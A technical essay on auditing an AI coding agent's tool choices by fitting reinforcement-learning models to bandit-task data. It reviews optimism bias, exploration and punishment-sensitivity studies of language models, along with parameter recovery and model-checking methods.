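Software searches for the best parameter values by starting from one set and adjusting it until the likelihood stops rising. The search can stop at a local maximum, where small changes no longer help but a better fit exists elsewhere. The usual remedy, which Wilson and Collins recommend, is to start from many random points, keep the best result, and add starting points until that result stops improving.

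In *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) analyse why the problem is hard. In their starting model, a reward received k trials ago adds αβ(1 − α)^k to an option's current value, so its influence shrinks by the same proportion at every step. Requiring this constant proportion makes the problem non-convex, so an uphill search isn't guaranteed to reach the highest peak. Zhu and colleagues drop the requirement when fitting the weights of past rewards, and ask only that an older reward never counts for more than a newer one. The looser problem has no lower peaks for a search to get stuck on, and the software can find its best solution. A second, smaller search then looks for the α and β whose curve comes closest to the fitted weights.

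The tests of the new method used 1,000 simulated sessions of 200 choices for each version of the game. With two options, Bayesian sampling was slightly more accurate than the other methods. For the simplest model, sampling took about 1.4 seconds per session, repeated uphill search took about 0.4 seconds, and the fastest version of the new method took about 0.01 seconds. With ten options and more parameters, repeated uphill search could take much longer than sampling and give worse answers.

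In the simple case, the slowest of these methods would take an auditor with 200 runs less than five minutes, much less work than collecting the data. The method's speed therefore matters less than the ceiling it gives on the log-likelihood. The looser problem allows everything the original allows and more, so the original's best log-likelihood can't be higher than the looser problem's. If the auditor's own fit comes close to this ceiling, no other setting can fit much better. If the gap is large, either the fit or the ceiling is poor. The method does not cover the model with α+ and α−, in which the influence of an old reward depends on whether later results were good or bad. For that model, the auditor still has to rely on many starting points or on sampling.

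A good search can also return only one of several equally good answers. Xie simulated players and fitted each player's 150 choices with the same type of model that had generated them. In every condition, at least 85% of the players had two or more parameter settings tied exactly for best. The ties came from a choice rule that depends only on which option ranks highest, so small changes in a parameter often don't affect the fit. Softmax rarely produces exact ties, but it can produce near-ties, which a single estimate doesn't show.

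### Models that must compete

A learning model fitted on its own always returns a learning rate, even for an agent that does not learn. The auditor therefore fits several models to the same choices. Wilson and Collins use five in their worked examples: no learning, win-stay–lose-shift, Rescorla–Wagner, the choice kernel, and the last two combined. For the coding agent, the set should also include models with separate learning rates, forgetting and lapses. The last column of the table gives each model's prediction for a test tool that starts to fail.

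| Model | How it chooses | Free parameters | After the tool starts to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Picks X with a fixed probability | 1 | Uses the tool as often as before |
| Win-stay–lose-shift | Repeats after a win and switches after a loss, apart from some random choices | 1 | Usually switches after one failure |
| One learning rate | Rescorla–Wagner with softmax | 2 | Leaves gradually, and regains trust at the same rate |
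| Two learning rates | The same with α+ and α− | 3 | Leaves at a pace set by α− |
| Forgetting | The value of an unused option also fades | 0 or 1 extra | Leaves later, because the unused shell has lost value |
| Perseveration (choice kernel) | Repeats what it has chosen most in the recent past | 2 alone, 2 extra in a learning model | Alone, stays whatever the results; combined, leaves late |
| Lapses | Chooses at random on a fixed share of trials | 1 extra | Makes an occasional shell call for no reason |

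An optimistic learner and an agent that simply repeats its choices both tend to stay with an option that succeeded early. If the auditor fits only learning models, a habit of repeating may therefore look like an optimism bias. The two lead to very different forecasts, because the optimist leaves after enough failures while the pure repeater never does. None of the eight models compared in the 2024 study of biased reinforcement learners included this habit, called perseveration, which could explain some of the reason the two-rate versions usually beat the one-rate versions.

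Forgetting raises a similar problem. Li and colleagues fitted their Iowa gambling task data with a decay rule, under which values fade over time. Zhu and colleagues' basic model uses a single α for both learning and fading, so an option's value falls by the same proportion whether the agent tries it and fails or ignores it. Such a model may fit the record well, but it can't measure a reaction specific to failure, which is what the auditor of the coding agent is looking for.

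Every model should include some terms that are not what the audit is studying, such as a preference for the first option listed. The 2024 study included a term for this preference and estimated it at 1.18 on average, which means choosing the first option 76% of the time when both options have equal value.

### Scoring the models

The model with the most parameters nearly always has the highest likelihood on the data used to fit it, because extra parameters can fit accidents of the record. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, corrects for this with a penalty:

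BIC = −2 × log L + k × log T

Here L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, k the number of free parameters and T the number of choices. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. With 100 choices, an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.3 to lower the BIC, and with 20,000 choices by more than about 5. Fitting three parameters to each of 200 runs, instead of three to all the runs pooled, adds 597 parameters. With 100 choices per run, the separate fits have a lower BIC only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than about 0.15 per choice.

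BIC is quick to compute but unsuitable for hierarchical fits, because a parameter constrained by the group average is less free to vary than an ordinary one, so the parameter count k has no clear value. Leave-one-out scores don't require counting parameters. The auditor removes one piece of data, fits the model to the rest, and records the log-probability that this fit gives to the missing piece. The auditor repeats this for every piece, adds up the results to get the model's score, and chooses the model with the highest total. Software can usually approximate this score from a single Bayesian fit.

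The auditor should hold out whole runs rather than single choices. When a single choice is held out, the rest of the run still helps set that run's parameters, so the score measures how well the model fills gaps in a run it has mostly seen. Holding out a whole run tests whether the model can predict a new one. Wilson and Collins warn that holding out data is not always possible, since a person may give only one short session, but an auditor can nearly always run the agent again.

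Either score only ranks the models that the auditor thought to include. Wilson and Collins recount a simulation in which the better option became the worse one partway through. A reinforcement learner made the choices, but the only candidate models were a choice kernel and win-stay–lose-shift. The choice kernel scored better because learners repeat their choices most of the time. But it ignores rewards, so it could never have learned to switch to the other option. If an auditor chose between the same two models for the coding agent, the winner would predict that the agent never abandons a broken tool. Generative checks are designed to catch such failures, but a simple baseline gives an earlier warning.

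### Predicting held-out choices

The auditor fits the learning model to some of the runs, then compares how often the model and a baseline rule, "repeat the last choice", correctly predict each next choice in the other runs. For DeepSeek in the game described above, the rule would be right at least 97% of the time, even though it ignores rewards. A learning model that was right 95% of the time would therefore be worse than the baseline.

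Accuracy alone is a crude measure because the rule never predicts a switch, which is the event that matters for the test tool. The auditor should therefore also compare log-probabilities, giving the baseline a fixed probability of repeating, estimated from the fitting runs. The auditor should report both comparisons separately for choices that follow a failure. Xie adds three more baselines that ignore rewards: how often players choose each option overall, how often they move from each option to each of the others, and the probability of repeating a choice made several trials earlier.

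A model can clearly beat these baselines without capturing how the agent uses rewards. Xie simulated players that chose among four options by learned value alone, apart from some random choices, and trained a LLaMA language model to predict them. With rewards hidden, LLaMA still gave the actual choice a typical probability of 0.62, compared with 0.68 with rewards and 0.25 for guessing. Past choices depend on past rewards, so a predictor can do well without seeing the rewards. Xie then replaced the rewards in each record with another player's. Rescorla–Wagner had predicted the original choices less well than LLaMA, at 0.57, but after the swap its predictions changed more like the original player's choices would. In a second game LLaMA did better on both tests, so neither type of model is always safer. An auditor wants to know what happens when the results change, so a small lead in ordinary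 accuracy is a weak reason to prefer a model.

This step should give the auditor an estimate and an interval for each parameter, the scores of all the rival models, and the held-out results beside the baseline. For a pooled fit, the auditor can get the intervals by resampling whole runs with replacement and refitting many times. For the coding agent, the interval for α− matters most. With the tool valued at 0.9 and the shell at 0.5, an interval from 0.1 to 0.2 means that the shell becomes the more likely choice after three to six failures, while an interval from 0.1 to 0.6 means one to six. If the learning model predicts choices after failures no better than "repeat the last choice" does, the auditor has no basis for a forecast from α−, however narrow its interval.

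## Reading optimism bias, exploration and sensitivity to punishment

Suppose the fit gives the coding agent an α− of 0.1 with a narrow interval, and the learning model beats the baseline on choices after a failure. The auditor still has to work out whether 0.1 is low for a language model and whether something other than indifference to bad news produced it. Published fits provide values for comparison, but researchers use "optimism", "exploration" and "punishment sensitivity" for different quantities across studies, so two values with the same name often can't be compared.

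### Optimism bias

Optimism bias is reported as α+ − α−. Schubert and colleagues have studied it most closely, using Claude v1.3, a language model from the spring of 2023. They fitted each run separately, with weak priors. Across the four casinos, α+ averaged 0.87 and α− averaged 0.10, which gives a bias of 0.77. Claude did learn, as the reward it missed by picking the worse machine fell from 9 cents a visit at the start to 5 cents at the end, in a game where a win paid 50 cents.

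Rates this unequal distort the value that the learning model assigns to a machine. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value of a machine that pays with probability p settles on average at

Q* = pα+ / (pα+ + (1 − p)α−)

because at that point the average rise after wins equals the average fall after losses. With equal rates, Q* is simply p. With Claude's rates, a machine that pays a quarter of the time settles at 0.74, and one that pays three quarters of the time at 0.96. A machine that the player has never tried keeps its starting value of 0.5. After an early win, such a player will usually stay with a poor machine because it still looks better than an unknown one. A coding agent with these rates would go on favouring a test tool that failed three times out of four over a shell that it valued at 0.5.

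The second game suggests that "optimism" may be the wrong word for this asymmetry. Claude played 24 runs of 16 blocks, each with one casino and 40 visits, and won or lost one point per visit. In the blocks that also showed the other machine's result, the asymmetry reversed for that machine. A good result from the chosen machine and a bad result from the other one both suggest that the player chose well. Schubert and colleagues therefore fitted a simpler model with one learning rate for results that support the choice and one for results that count against it. It beat the model with four rates, with an average posterior probability of 0.92. This pattern is confirmation bias, which can't be distinguished from optimism when the agent sees results only for the option it chose, as with the failing tool.

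In the third game, half the blocks mixed 40 of Claude's own choices with 40 results that the prompt attributed to "someone else". Claude learned from its own results at rates of 0.35 and 0.08. For the other player's results, a model with one learning rate beat a model with two, so Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry disappears when the agent does not make the choice. However, the one-rate model's average posterior probability was only 0.77. If the extra rate had never improved the fit, the BIC penalty alone would have put this figure at about 0.94, so the extra rate must have helped in some runs.

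The bias also differed between games for the same language model, from 0.77 in the casinos to 0.27 in the mixed blocks. Nearly all of the difference came from α+, while α− stayed at about 0.1. The stability of α− is mildly encouraging for an auditor who mainly needs that parameter, although two games and one old language model are weak evidence. None of the fitted cognitive models allowed for perseveration, which can look like an optimism bias.

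Schubert and colleagues argue that the asymmetry may be a rational response to the task rather than a flaw. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, only on these games. Each training game had new win probabilities, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and training adjusted the weights to earn as much reward as possible. The weights then stayed fixed, as a language model's do. Earlier work had shown that networks trained this way come close to the best possible strategy. These networks earned more than both Claude and people, and fitting the cognitive models to their choices gave the same results: optimism about the chosen machine, pessimism about the other one, and no asymmetry for choices that they had not made.

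However, an ideal player can show this fitted bias while learning equally from wins and losses. A player that starts by treating every win probability as equally likely should move its estimate by 1/(n + 2) of the prediction error after the nth result from a machine. That is a third after the first result, a quarter after the second and a twelfth after the tenth, for wins and losses alike. The asymmetry appears when somebody fits a model with two fixed learning rates to the player's choices. The falling rate is probably partly responsible, because a late loss hardly changes the estimate of a player that has seen many results, and a model with fixed rates can represent this only with a low α−. A large fitted bias is therefore weak evidence that the agent's expectations are biased.

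The networks also trained on machines whose win probabilities never changed within a game. Discounting a few late failures is safe in such games, but riskier with a test tool, which can break. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether language models keep the asymmetry when it reduces their reward.

Other models share Claude v1.3's bias. CogBench, by Coda-Forno and colleagues, covers 35 language models from 2022 and 2023. It discusses seven well-known ones in detail and reports a very strong optimism bias in all of them except Google's text-bison. The paper plots the bias on a scale where 0 is a random player and 1 is the average person, which is useful for comparing models but not for predicting what they will do. Learning rates of 0.9 for better-than-expected results and 0.5 for worse ones give a bias of 0.4, and so do rates of 0.5 and 0.1. But if the tool is valued at 0.9 and the shell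 at 0.5, the first player leaves the tool after one failure and the second after six, so an auditor should report both rates.

### Exploration

On CogBench's horizon task, six of the seven well-known models earned more than people, and text-bison was again the exception. Yet they hardly explored. Only LLaMA-2-70-chat, a version of LLaMA-2-70 with extra training for conversation, showed more random exploration than people. LLaMA-2-70 scored about the same but behaved very differently on this measure, so training for conversation can change how a model explores without much effect on how well it plays.

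An agent can score well without exploring because it sees four results before it makes any choice. Suppose the two machines' average payouts differ by 8 dollars, single payouts have a standard deviation of 8 dollars, and the agent has seen each machine pay out twice. The machine with the higher average so far is the better one 84% of the time. An agent that always picks that machine can outscore people who sometimes pick the worse machine by mistake.

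A low exploration score can have other causes. An agent that ignores the number of remaining rounds will score zero on both of CogBench's measures, even if it often tries the less familiar machine, so an auditor should check that the agent takes this number into account. Running at temperature zero, as CogBench does, also removes the randomness that sampling would add to the agent's choices.

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested newer language models and the effect of reasoning. They used two standard bandit tasks for which human data already existed. In the first, 45 people had each played 20 games of ten choices between two machines with stable average payouts. In the second, 31 people had each made 300 choices among four machines whose average payouts started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and then drifted. Every round, each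 average moved about 1.6% of the way back towards 50, plus a random change. Without the random changes, the best machine's lead of 20 points would halve in about 42 rounds, so a player has to keep checking the others.

The six language models, all released in 2024 or 2025, were three ordinary models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and three reasoning models (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1). Zhang and colleagues prompted the ordinary models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. For the reasoning models, they kept the prompt the same and turned the built-in reasoning on or off.

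Researchers often describe choices in such tasks by giving each option a score:

score = expected payout + φ × uncertainty + ρ × (1 if chosen last time, otherwise 0)

A softmax with inverse temperature β then turns the scores into choices. A positive φ means directed exploration, because the player accepts a lower expected payout to try an option it knows less about. A low β means random exploration, and ρ measures the tendency to repeat a choice. The code Zhang and colleagues released with the journal version fits this kind of model with β alone, with β and φ, and with all three parameters.

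Reasoning increased directed exploration in both tasks. With two stable machines, reasoning models used both kinds of exploration at about the same level as people. With four drifting machines, they did not explore effectively, and people missed less reward than any language model or standard algorithm. Without reasoning, the language models did about as well as people in the stable task but fell behind much faster in the drifting one. Reasoning closed that gap in some settings. The coding agent's situation is closer to the drifting task because tools break and get repaired, so the auditor can't assume that an agent with a high φ will notice in time that its tool has changed.

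Reasoning may also raise φ because the agent recognises the task as a bandit problem and applies a textbook algorithm. One such algorithm, upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty very much like φ. If the provider shows the reasoning, the auditor can search it for the names of these algorithms.

These results don't conflict with CogBench's, partly because "random exploration" means something different in each. A careless player that makes errors at the same rate in every game has a low β, which the softmax model counts as random exploration. The same player scores zero for random exploration on the horizon task, because its errors don't increase when more choices remain. The two measures therefore aren't comparable, and the studies can't be used together to show that language models have begun to explore more since 2023.

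### Sensitivity to punishment

For the coding agent, the relevant punishment sensitivity is α−. The model that Li and colleagues fitted to the Iowa gambling task uses a loss weight λ instead. A gain of x points is worth x^α and a loss of x points is worth −λx^α, so a λ of 2 means a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. In their card-sorting task, the punishment sensitivity p is the share of attention that a player redirects after being told "incorrect".

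The five language models are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, from early 2025. The table gives average fitted values. The parameter A is the share of a deck's old value kept after each round of the Iowa task.

| Player | λ, Iowa task | A, Iowa task | p, card sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.924 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.949 |
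| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.953 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.9997 |
| o4-mini | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.87 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |

Li and colleagues conclude that every model except GPT-4o reacts more strongly to penalties than people do. The evidence is weak for Claude and Gemini, whose average sensitivity to punishment (λ) differs from the human average by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. They still tend to rank higher than people because half of the people had a λ below 0.59, while a few had very high values that raised the human average. The gap between the averages is clearly larger for o4-mini and DeepSeek.

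The effect of a penalty also depends on how quickly its weight fades. Each round, the Iowa model multiplies a deck's old value by A and adds the new result. After ten rounds, a penalty keeps about 3% of its weight at the human average of A and 80% at DeepSeek's. DeepSeek could therefore avoid a deck for a long time after a penalty even if its λ were 1. Li and colleagues call A a learning rate, but raising it has the opposite effect to raising the Rescorla–Wagner α, where a value of 0.98 means that a single new result replaces almost everything the player had learned.

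The way outcomes are scored also matters for interpreting λ. In the last ten rounds, Claude drew from deck D 88% of the time and o4-mini from deck C 80% of the time, while people drew from both about equally. o4-mini and DeepSeek both preferred C, the deck with more frequent but smaller penalties, which seems odd because they have the highest λ. A possible explanation is that analysts usually enter the net result of each round. A card that wins 50 points and loses 40 then counts as a gain of 10, so λ never applies to it. A failed tool call scored as 0 also gives no information about λ.

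Even where there are losses, the choices may not separate λ from α−. If a machine adds or subtracts one point with equal probability, a player that counts losses double will value it at −0.5 in the long run. So will a player that counts losses and gains equally but learns three times as fast from losses as from gains. The two players differ in how quickly they react, which is what the auditor wants to know.

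The Cambridge gambling task is a useful check because it involves losses but no learning. The player sees ten boxes, such as six red and four blue, and bets between 5% and 95% of its points on the colour that hides a coin. DeepSeek and o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds, and their fitted risk aversion was far below that of people. So the two models with the highest weight on losses in the Iowa task took the most risk in the Cambridge task. Both results would make sense if the models were just maximising their expected points, which requires avoiding the bad decks in the Iowa task and betting the maximum in the Cambridge task. In that case, neither parameter describes an attitude to loss that would carry over to another game.

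Suppose a player in the card-sorting task gives 80% of its attention to colour and 10% each to shape and number, matches by colour, and is told "incorrect". Its attention to colour is multiplied by 1 − p, and the share it gives up is divided between shape and number. The chance that it matches by colour again on the next card is about 20% at the average human settings and about 1% at DeepSeek's. A coding agent that treated its tools the way DeepSeek treats sorting rules would stop using the test tool after one failure.

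These high values may partly reflect the prompt, which told the models that "if you receive error messages, it's time to adjust your rule". People read the same instructions, so the comparison with them is fair, but p then measures how well a player follows advice as much as how it reacts to failure by default. Even an ideal player makes one perseverative error at every unannounced rule change. If it then picks the wrong one of the two remaining rules half the time, it makes twice as many perseverative errors as other errors. All the language models except DeepSeek made more perseverative errors than other errors, but this is not by itself evidence of rigidity.

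λ and p rank the five language models in the same order, except that Gemini and o4-mini swap places. Random orderings would agree this closely only once in 24 times. So rankings may carry over between games even where values don't, but the evidence is weak because there are only five models. The rankings may also agree because stronger models play both games closer to the ideal.

Some human–model comparisons have no parameter for punishment. In the two-machine task used by Zhang and colleagues, the average payouts centre on zero, so random play would lose points about half the time. The scoring rule with φ and ρ treats a loss of five points only as a result ten points below a gain of five, so it can fit the choices well without showing whether losses have a special effect.

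Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, used a game in which a player looks for food near a predator. It chooses one of nine locations. Location x pays x² points if the predator stays away, and an attack costs 10 points. Attacks are more likely at higher locations, but the player has to learn how likely, separately for two predators. It first plays 120 trials alone and then 60 with a partner. The fitted value of a location is

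value of x = chance of safety × (x²)^θ − chance of attack × 10^θ

One parameter, θ, changes the weight of both gains and losses. At location 9, the possible gain of 81 points weighs 8.1 times as much as the loss of 10 when θ is 1, and 3.9 times as much when θ is 0.65. A player with a low θ therefore prefers safer locations.

Okada and colleagues tested only Llama-3.3-70B, a model from December 2024. The average θ was 0.65 for 100 agents and 0.74 for 764 people, and the agents chose somewhat safer locations. The agents may give more weight to attacks or less weight to large gains. The fit can't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't show that the agents are more sensitive to punishment. The learning rate, 0.71 for the agents and 0.53 for people, can't distinguish them either. It applies equally to attacks and safe trials, and the model divides it by the square root of the number of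 encounters, so after 60 encounters with a predator a rate of 0.71 falls to 0.09.

A simpler measure from the same study suggests the opposite. In the paired trials, Okada and colleagues estimated that people moved back 0.36 of a location more after an attack than after a safe trial, while agents moved back only 0.04 more. These agents were not the 100 described above. Their prompts also described an attitude to risk, which may have made them less responsive. Still, an agent that chooses cautiously on average may hardly react to a new loss, and when a tool fails, that reaction matters more than its average caution.

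The descriptions of risk attitude had a large effect. Agents described as cautious had a θ of 0.33 and suffered attacks in 15% of their later solo trials, while those described as bold had a θ of 1.40 and suffered attacks in 58%. Li and colleagues saw no qualitative change across prompt variants that included role-play with different attitudes to risk, but they looked at GPT-4o's general pattern of choices in other games, so both findings may be right. For an auditor, it is safer to assume that a line in the system prompt can change the fitted value.

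The same number has a different meaning in each of these models:

| Parameter | What a value of 0.95 means |
|---|---|
| α− (Rescorla–Wagner) | One failure takes a tool's value from 0.9 to below 0.05 |
| λ (Iowa task) | A loss counts slightly less than an equal gain |
| p (card sorting) | Attention to a rejected rule falls to 5% of what it was |
| θ (predator task) | The player is slightly cautious, about gains as well as losses |

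The published values are therefore a poor guide to whether the coding agent's α− of 0.1 is low. The closest match, Claude v1.3, had almost the same α− but is more than three years old, and the newest language models named in this section date from 2025. The auditor would get a better comparison by running three or four current agents through the same game, with the same instructions and the same learning model. This would show whether 0.1 is unusual, and because the answers are one token long, it would add little to the cost of the audit.

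## Checking whether the estimates can be trusted

Suppose the estimated α− is near 0.3 for the comparison agents and 0.1 for the coding agent. The agents may really differ, but the gap could also come from a record with too few failures, a habit that the learning model leaves out, or a limit the auditor set on β. Simulation exposes most of these faults. It takes little compute because the learning model generates the choices, so the auditor doesn't have to call a language model.

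### Parameter recovery

In a parameter recovery test, the auditor picks values for α+, α− and β, simulates a learning model with those values playing the game, and fits the same type of model to the simulated choices. If the fitted values aren't close to the chosen ones, the auditor has no reason to trust the values fitted to a real agent. The simulated game needs the same payoffs and the same number of trials and runs as the real one.

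Recovery often fails because α and β can stand in for each other. Suppose both options start at zero and X gives a reward of 1. The value of X is now α, so the choice depends only on the product αβ. A slow learner that follows its values strictly (α = 0.1, β = 10) and a faster learner that follows them loosely (α = 0.2, β = 5) both choose X again with a probability of 0.731. Later results separate them, but some do so much better than others:

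| Results from X so far | Chance of X at α = 0.1, β = 10 | Chance of X at α = 0.2, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Two wins | 0.870 | 0.858 |
| Ten wins | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Ten wins, then three failures | 0.991 | 0.908 |
| Ten wins, then six failures | 0.970 | 0.763 |

An auditor would need roughly 3,000 choices made after two wins to tell the two settings apart, but only a couple of dozen made after ten wins and six failures. The last row also matches the coding agent's situation, where a tool worked for a long time and then broke. In that row, one setting predicts a 3% chance of switching and the other predicts 24%. A game without long strings of failures can therefore leave the auditor with two settings that fit equally well but give different predictions for the case that matters.

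Published recovery figures for learning rates are mediocre. *BioLLMAgent* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a learning model of the Iowa gambling task with a fixed set of preferences taken from a language model. Zuo and colleagues fitted the learning model to data from drug users and healthy people and tested how well they could recover its parameters. The correlation between true and recovered values averaged 0.68 for the learning rate after rewards and 0.69 for the learning rate after punishments, compared with 0.87 for the weight on how often a deck wins and 0.92 for the tendency to repeat choices. They call recovery of the learning rates "moderate but acceptable", which may be fair for comparing groups of patients. But a correlation of 0.69 is poor for a single forecast, because it means that true differences account for less than half of the variation in the estimates. Recovery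 of the optimism bias should be even worse, because the bias is the difference between two such estimates and includes the errors of both.

A correlation can also hide a consistent error. If every estimate were twice the true value, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* plots the average estimate against the true value at several levels of choice noise, which is more informative. In the learning model it tested, recovery was good for learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3, as long as the noise was not high. Above 0.5, the estimates hardly changed with the true learning rate and mostly reflected the noise. Estimates of the noise parameter had almost no bias. If the casino game behaves the same way, the α− of 0.10 that Schubert and colleagues found for Claude v1.3 is believable, but their α+ of 0.87 could result from almost any high true value. However, the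 paper used a different game and model, so an auditor would have to run the simulation for the casino game to find out.

For the coding agent, the auditor only needs to separate an α− of 0.1 (six failures before the shell becomes the likelier choice) from one of 0.2 (three failures). This is a narrower test than a correlation over all possible values. The auditor can simulate a few hundred complete data sets at each value and see how much the two sets of estimates overlap. If they overlap a lot, the auditor can't use this game to distinguish three failures from six, and needs longer runs or more failures.

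Bayesian fits can also be checked with simulation-based calibration. The auditor draws many parameter values from the prior, simulates choices from each, and checks that the fit's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) shows that a useless estimate can pass this test. Its model describes choices under uncertainty with one parameter for how strictly choices follow expected utility, much like β, and others for the agent's beliefs and how much it values each outcome. The fit recovered the strictness parameter precisely. The beliefs and values traded off against each other, and their joint posterior was hardly narrower than the prior, yet each parameter passed the calibration test when tested alone. This is possible because the true values are drawn from the prior, so a 90% interval that merely repeats the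 prior still contains them 90% of the time.

Helzner then added choices with known probabilities, which made the agent's values identifiable in principle, meaning that unlimited data would pin them down. But with the same total number of choices, the interval shrank by less than 1%. An auditor should therefore compare the interval for α− with the prior as well as test its calibration. In his own application, Helzner varied the sampling temperature of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, and reported an effect on strictness in two of the four combinations of model and task.

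### Habit that looks like optimism

Good parameter recovery shows that the fit works if the agent learns the way the model assumes, but the model may still omit something important. For optimism bias, the most likely omission is perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of their outcomes. A model without a term for perseveration can only reproduce the extra repetition by raising α+ and lowering α−.

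Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, use a choice rule that keeps the two apart:

P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_X − Q_Y) − φ(C_X − C_Y)))

Here C is a trace of past choices. After each choice, the trace of the chosen option moves a fraction τ of the way towards 1, and the other option's trace shrinks by the same fraction, whatever the results were. The weight φ sets how strongly the trace influences the next choice, and a positive φ means the agent tends to repeat past choices.

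A small example shows how large the false bias can be. An agent with equal learning rates of 0.5, β = 5, τ = 0.5 and φ = 1.5 starts with both values at 0.5 and chooses X once. After a win, X's value is 0.25 higher than the other option's and its trace is 0.5 higher, so the exponent is 5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.0 and the agent repeats X with a probability of 0.88. After a loss, the exponent is −1.25 + 0.75 = −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. A model with the same β but no trace gives these two probabilities only if α+ = 0.8 and α− = 0.2. Fitting that model would therefore give an optimism bias of 0.6, although the agent's true bias is zero.

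Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, found the same effect in full simulations. The simulated players had equal learning rates of 0.5 and a φ of 1.5, but fitting a model without a trace produced a clear optimism bias. The opposite error occurred when the players were optimistic and had no habit. Fitting a model with a trace but only one learning rate then produced a false habit. A hybrid model with a trace and two learning rates gave correct results in both cases.

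Sugawara and Katahira then fitted the models to data from 143 people. The usual model with two learning rates showed an optimism bias. The bias remained when they added a habit of repeating only the last choice, but disappeared when the habit could build up over several choices. A term for repeating the last choice is therefore not enough. Earlier analyses of two older data sets had reported unequal learning rates, and fitting the hybrid model confirmed the difference in only one of them. Hoxha and colleagues cite an analysis of nine human data sets that found both optimism and habit, so neither explanation should be the default.

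A learning rate that changes with experience can also produce a false bias. *Learning From Success or Failure?* (2020) fitted two fixed learning rates to 225 people and found that the rate after good results was clearly higher. When the rates could change during the game, the average difference disappeared. The ideal player described earlier shows a false bias for the same reason.

If two explanations both reproduce the choices, it hardly matters for forecasting which is right as long as habit and reward favor the same option, as they mostly do in an ordinary bandit game. Suppose the habitual agent in the example has used the test tool for so long that the tool's trace is close to 1, and that it values the tool at 0.9 and the shell at 0.5. After two failures, the chance that it keeps using the tool is 53%. The falsely optimistic model predicts 59%, which is close enough for most purposes.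 The model does much worse when habit and reward favor different options. If the harness has forced the agent to use the shell for a while, and the agent now values the tool at 0.7 and the shell at 0.5, the model predicts a 73% chance that the agent will return to the tool when the restriction ends. The true chance is 38%, because the habit is now attached to the shell.

To separate them, the auditor should fit the hybrid model with a gradual trace, after first running a separate recovery test on it because it has two more parameters to estimate. If the game hides the result of some choices, those choices produce no prediction error, so any extra tendency to repeat them points to habit. Forced choices, like the four at the start of the horizon task, also help because they break the link between what the agent prefers and what it has recently done.

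### Estimates at a boundary

Wang and colleagues' cap of 5 on β shows how an artificial limit can constrain a fit. In the game where both planets gave rewards a quarter of the time, the group estimates for every model and sampling setting lay between 4.998 and 4.999. By a rough calculation from its stated form, the prior gave such values a probability of about 3 in 10,000, so the choices must have pushed the estimates hard against the limit.

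By the earlier arithmetic, a β of 5, the cap, implies switching on about 22% of trials in this game, whereas DeepSeek's rare switching requires a β near 14. Gemini switched just as rarely under the strictest sampling setting, while GPT-4.1 switched after 9% of losses, which requires a β of about 9. These β values are if anything too low, because a loss shrinks the gap in value just before the agent chooses. The cap therefore understated β for all of these models and hid a difference between them. In the game where X paid off three quarters of the time, the value gap was up to 0.75, so the same cap implies about 2% switching, close to what DeepSeek did. The cap distorts one game much more than the other, which makes it harder to compare learning rates between the games.

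Wang and colleagues argue that the ceiling reflects "genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion". The over-determinism seems real, since the models did choose very rigidly, but that doesn't rule out distortion. If β can't rise far enough, the estimated learning rate has to compensate, and no one can tell by how much without refitting. Wang and colleagues later raise this doubt themselves and suggest adding perseveration, lapses or uncertainty to the model to settle it. They also found that estimates of β had almost no reliability between runs and attributed this to the ceiling, which left hardly any differences to measure.

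To check, the auditor raises the limit on β, say from 5 to 50, and fits again, which takes a few minutes. If β settles at, say, 14 and α− changes, the limit had distorted both of the old estimates. If β keeps rising with each new limit, the data can't determine its value, and the auditor should report a lower bound for β and how much α− varies as the limit rises. At temperature zero there may be no true β, because the apparent noise in the agent's choices then comes mostly from things the learning model leaves out.

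### Letting the fitted model play

All the fits so far predict one choice at a time from the agent's real history up to that point. In a generative check, the auditor has the fitted model play complete games without that history, receiving rewards for its own choices, and compares its behaviour with the agent's.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. Language models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program that adapted to their choices. Each language model saw only the ten most recent rounds. Sohail and colleagues compared four explanations of the choices: a fixed probability of working, Rescorla–Wagner reinforcement learning, and two strategies that predict what the employer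 will do.

For DeepSeek with an ordinary prompt, reinforcement learning won this comparison, beating the fixed probability by about four standard errors. Its score works out at a typical probability of about 95% for each choice that DeepSeek actually made. When the same fitted model played alone, it behaved like a different player:

| Player and winning model | Worked: observed | Worked: simulated | Switched: observed | Switched: simulated |
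|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, predicting the employer | 33.6% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek, reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 66.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1, reinforcement learning | 4.8% | 59.1% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5, predicting the employer | 34.3% | 32.4% | 53.1% | 42.6% |

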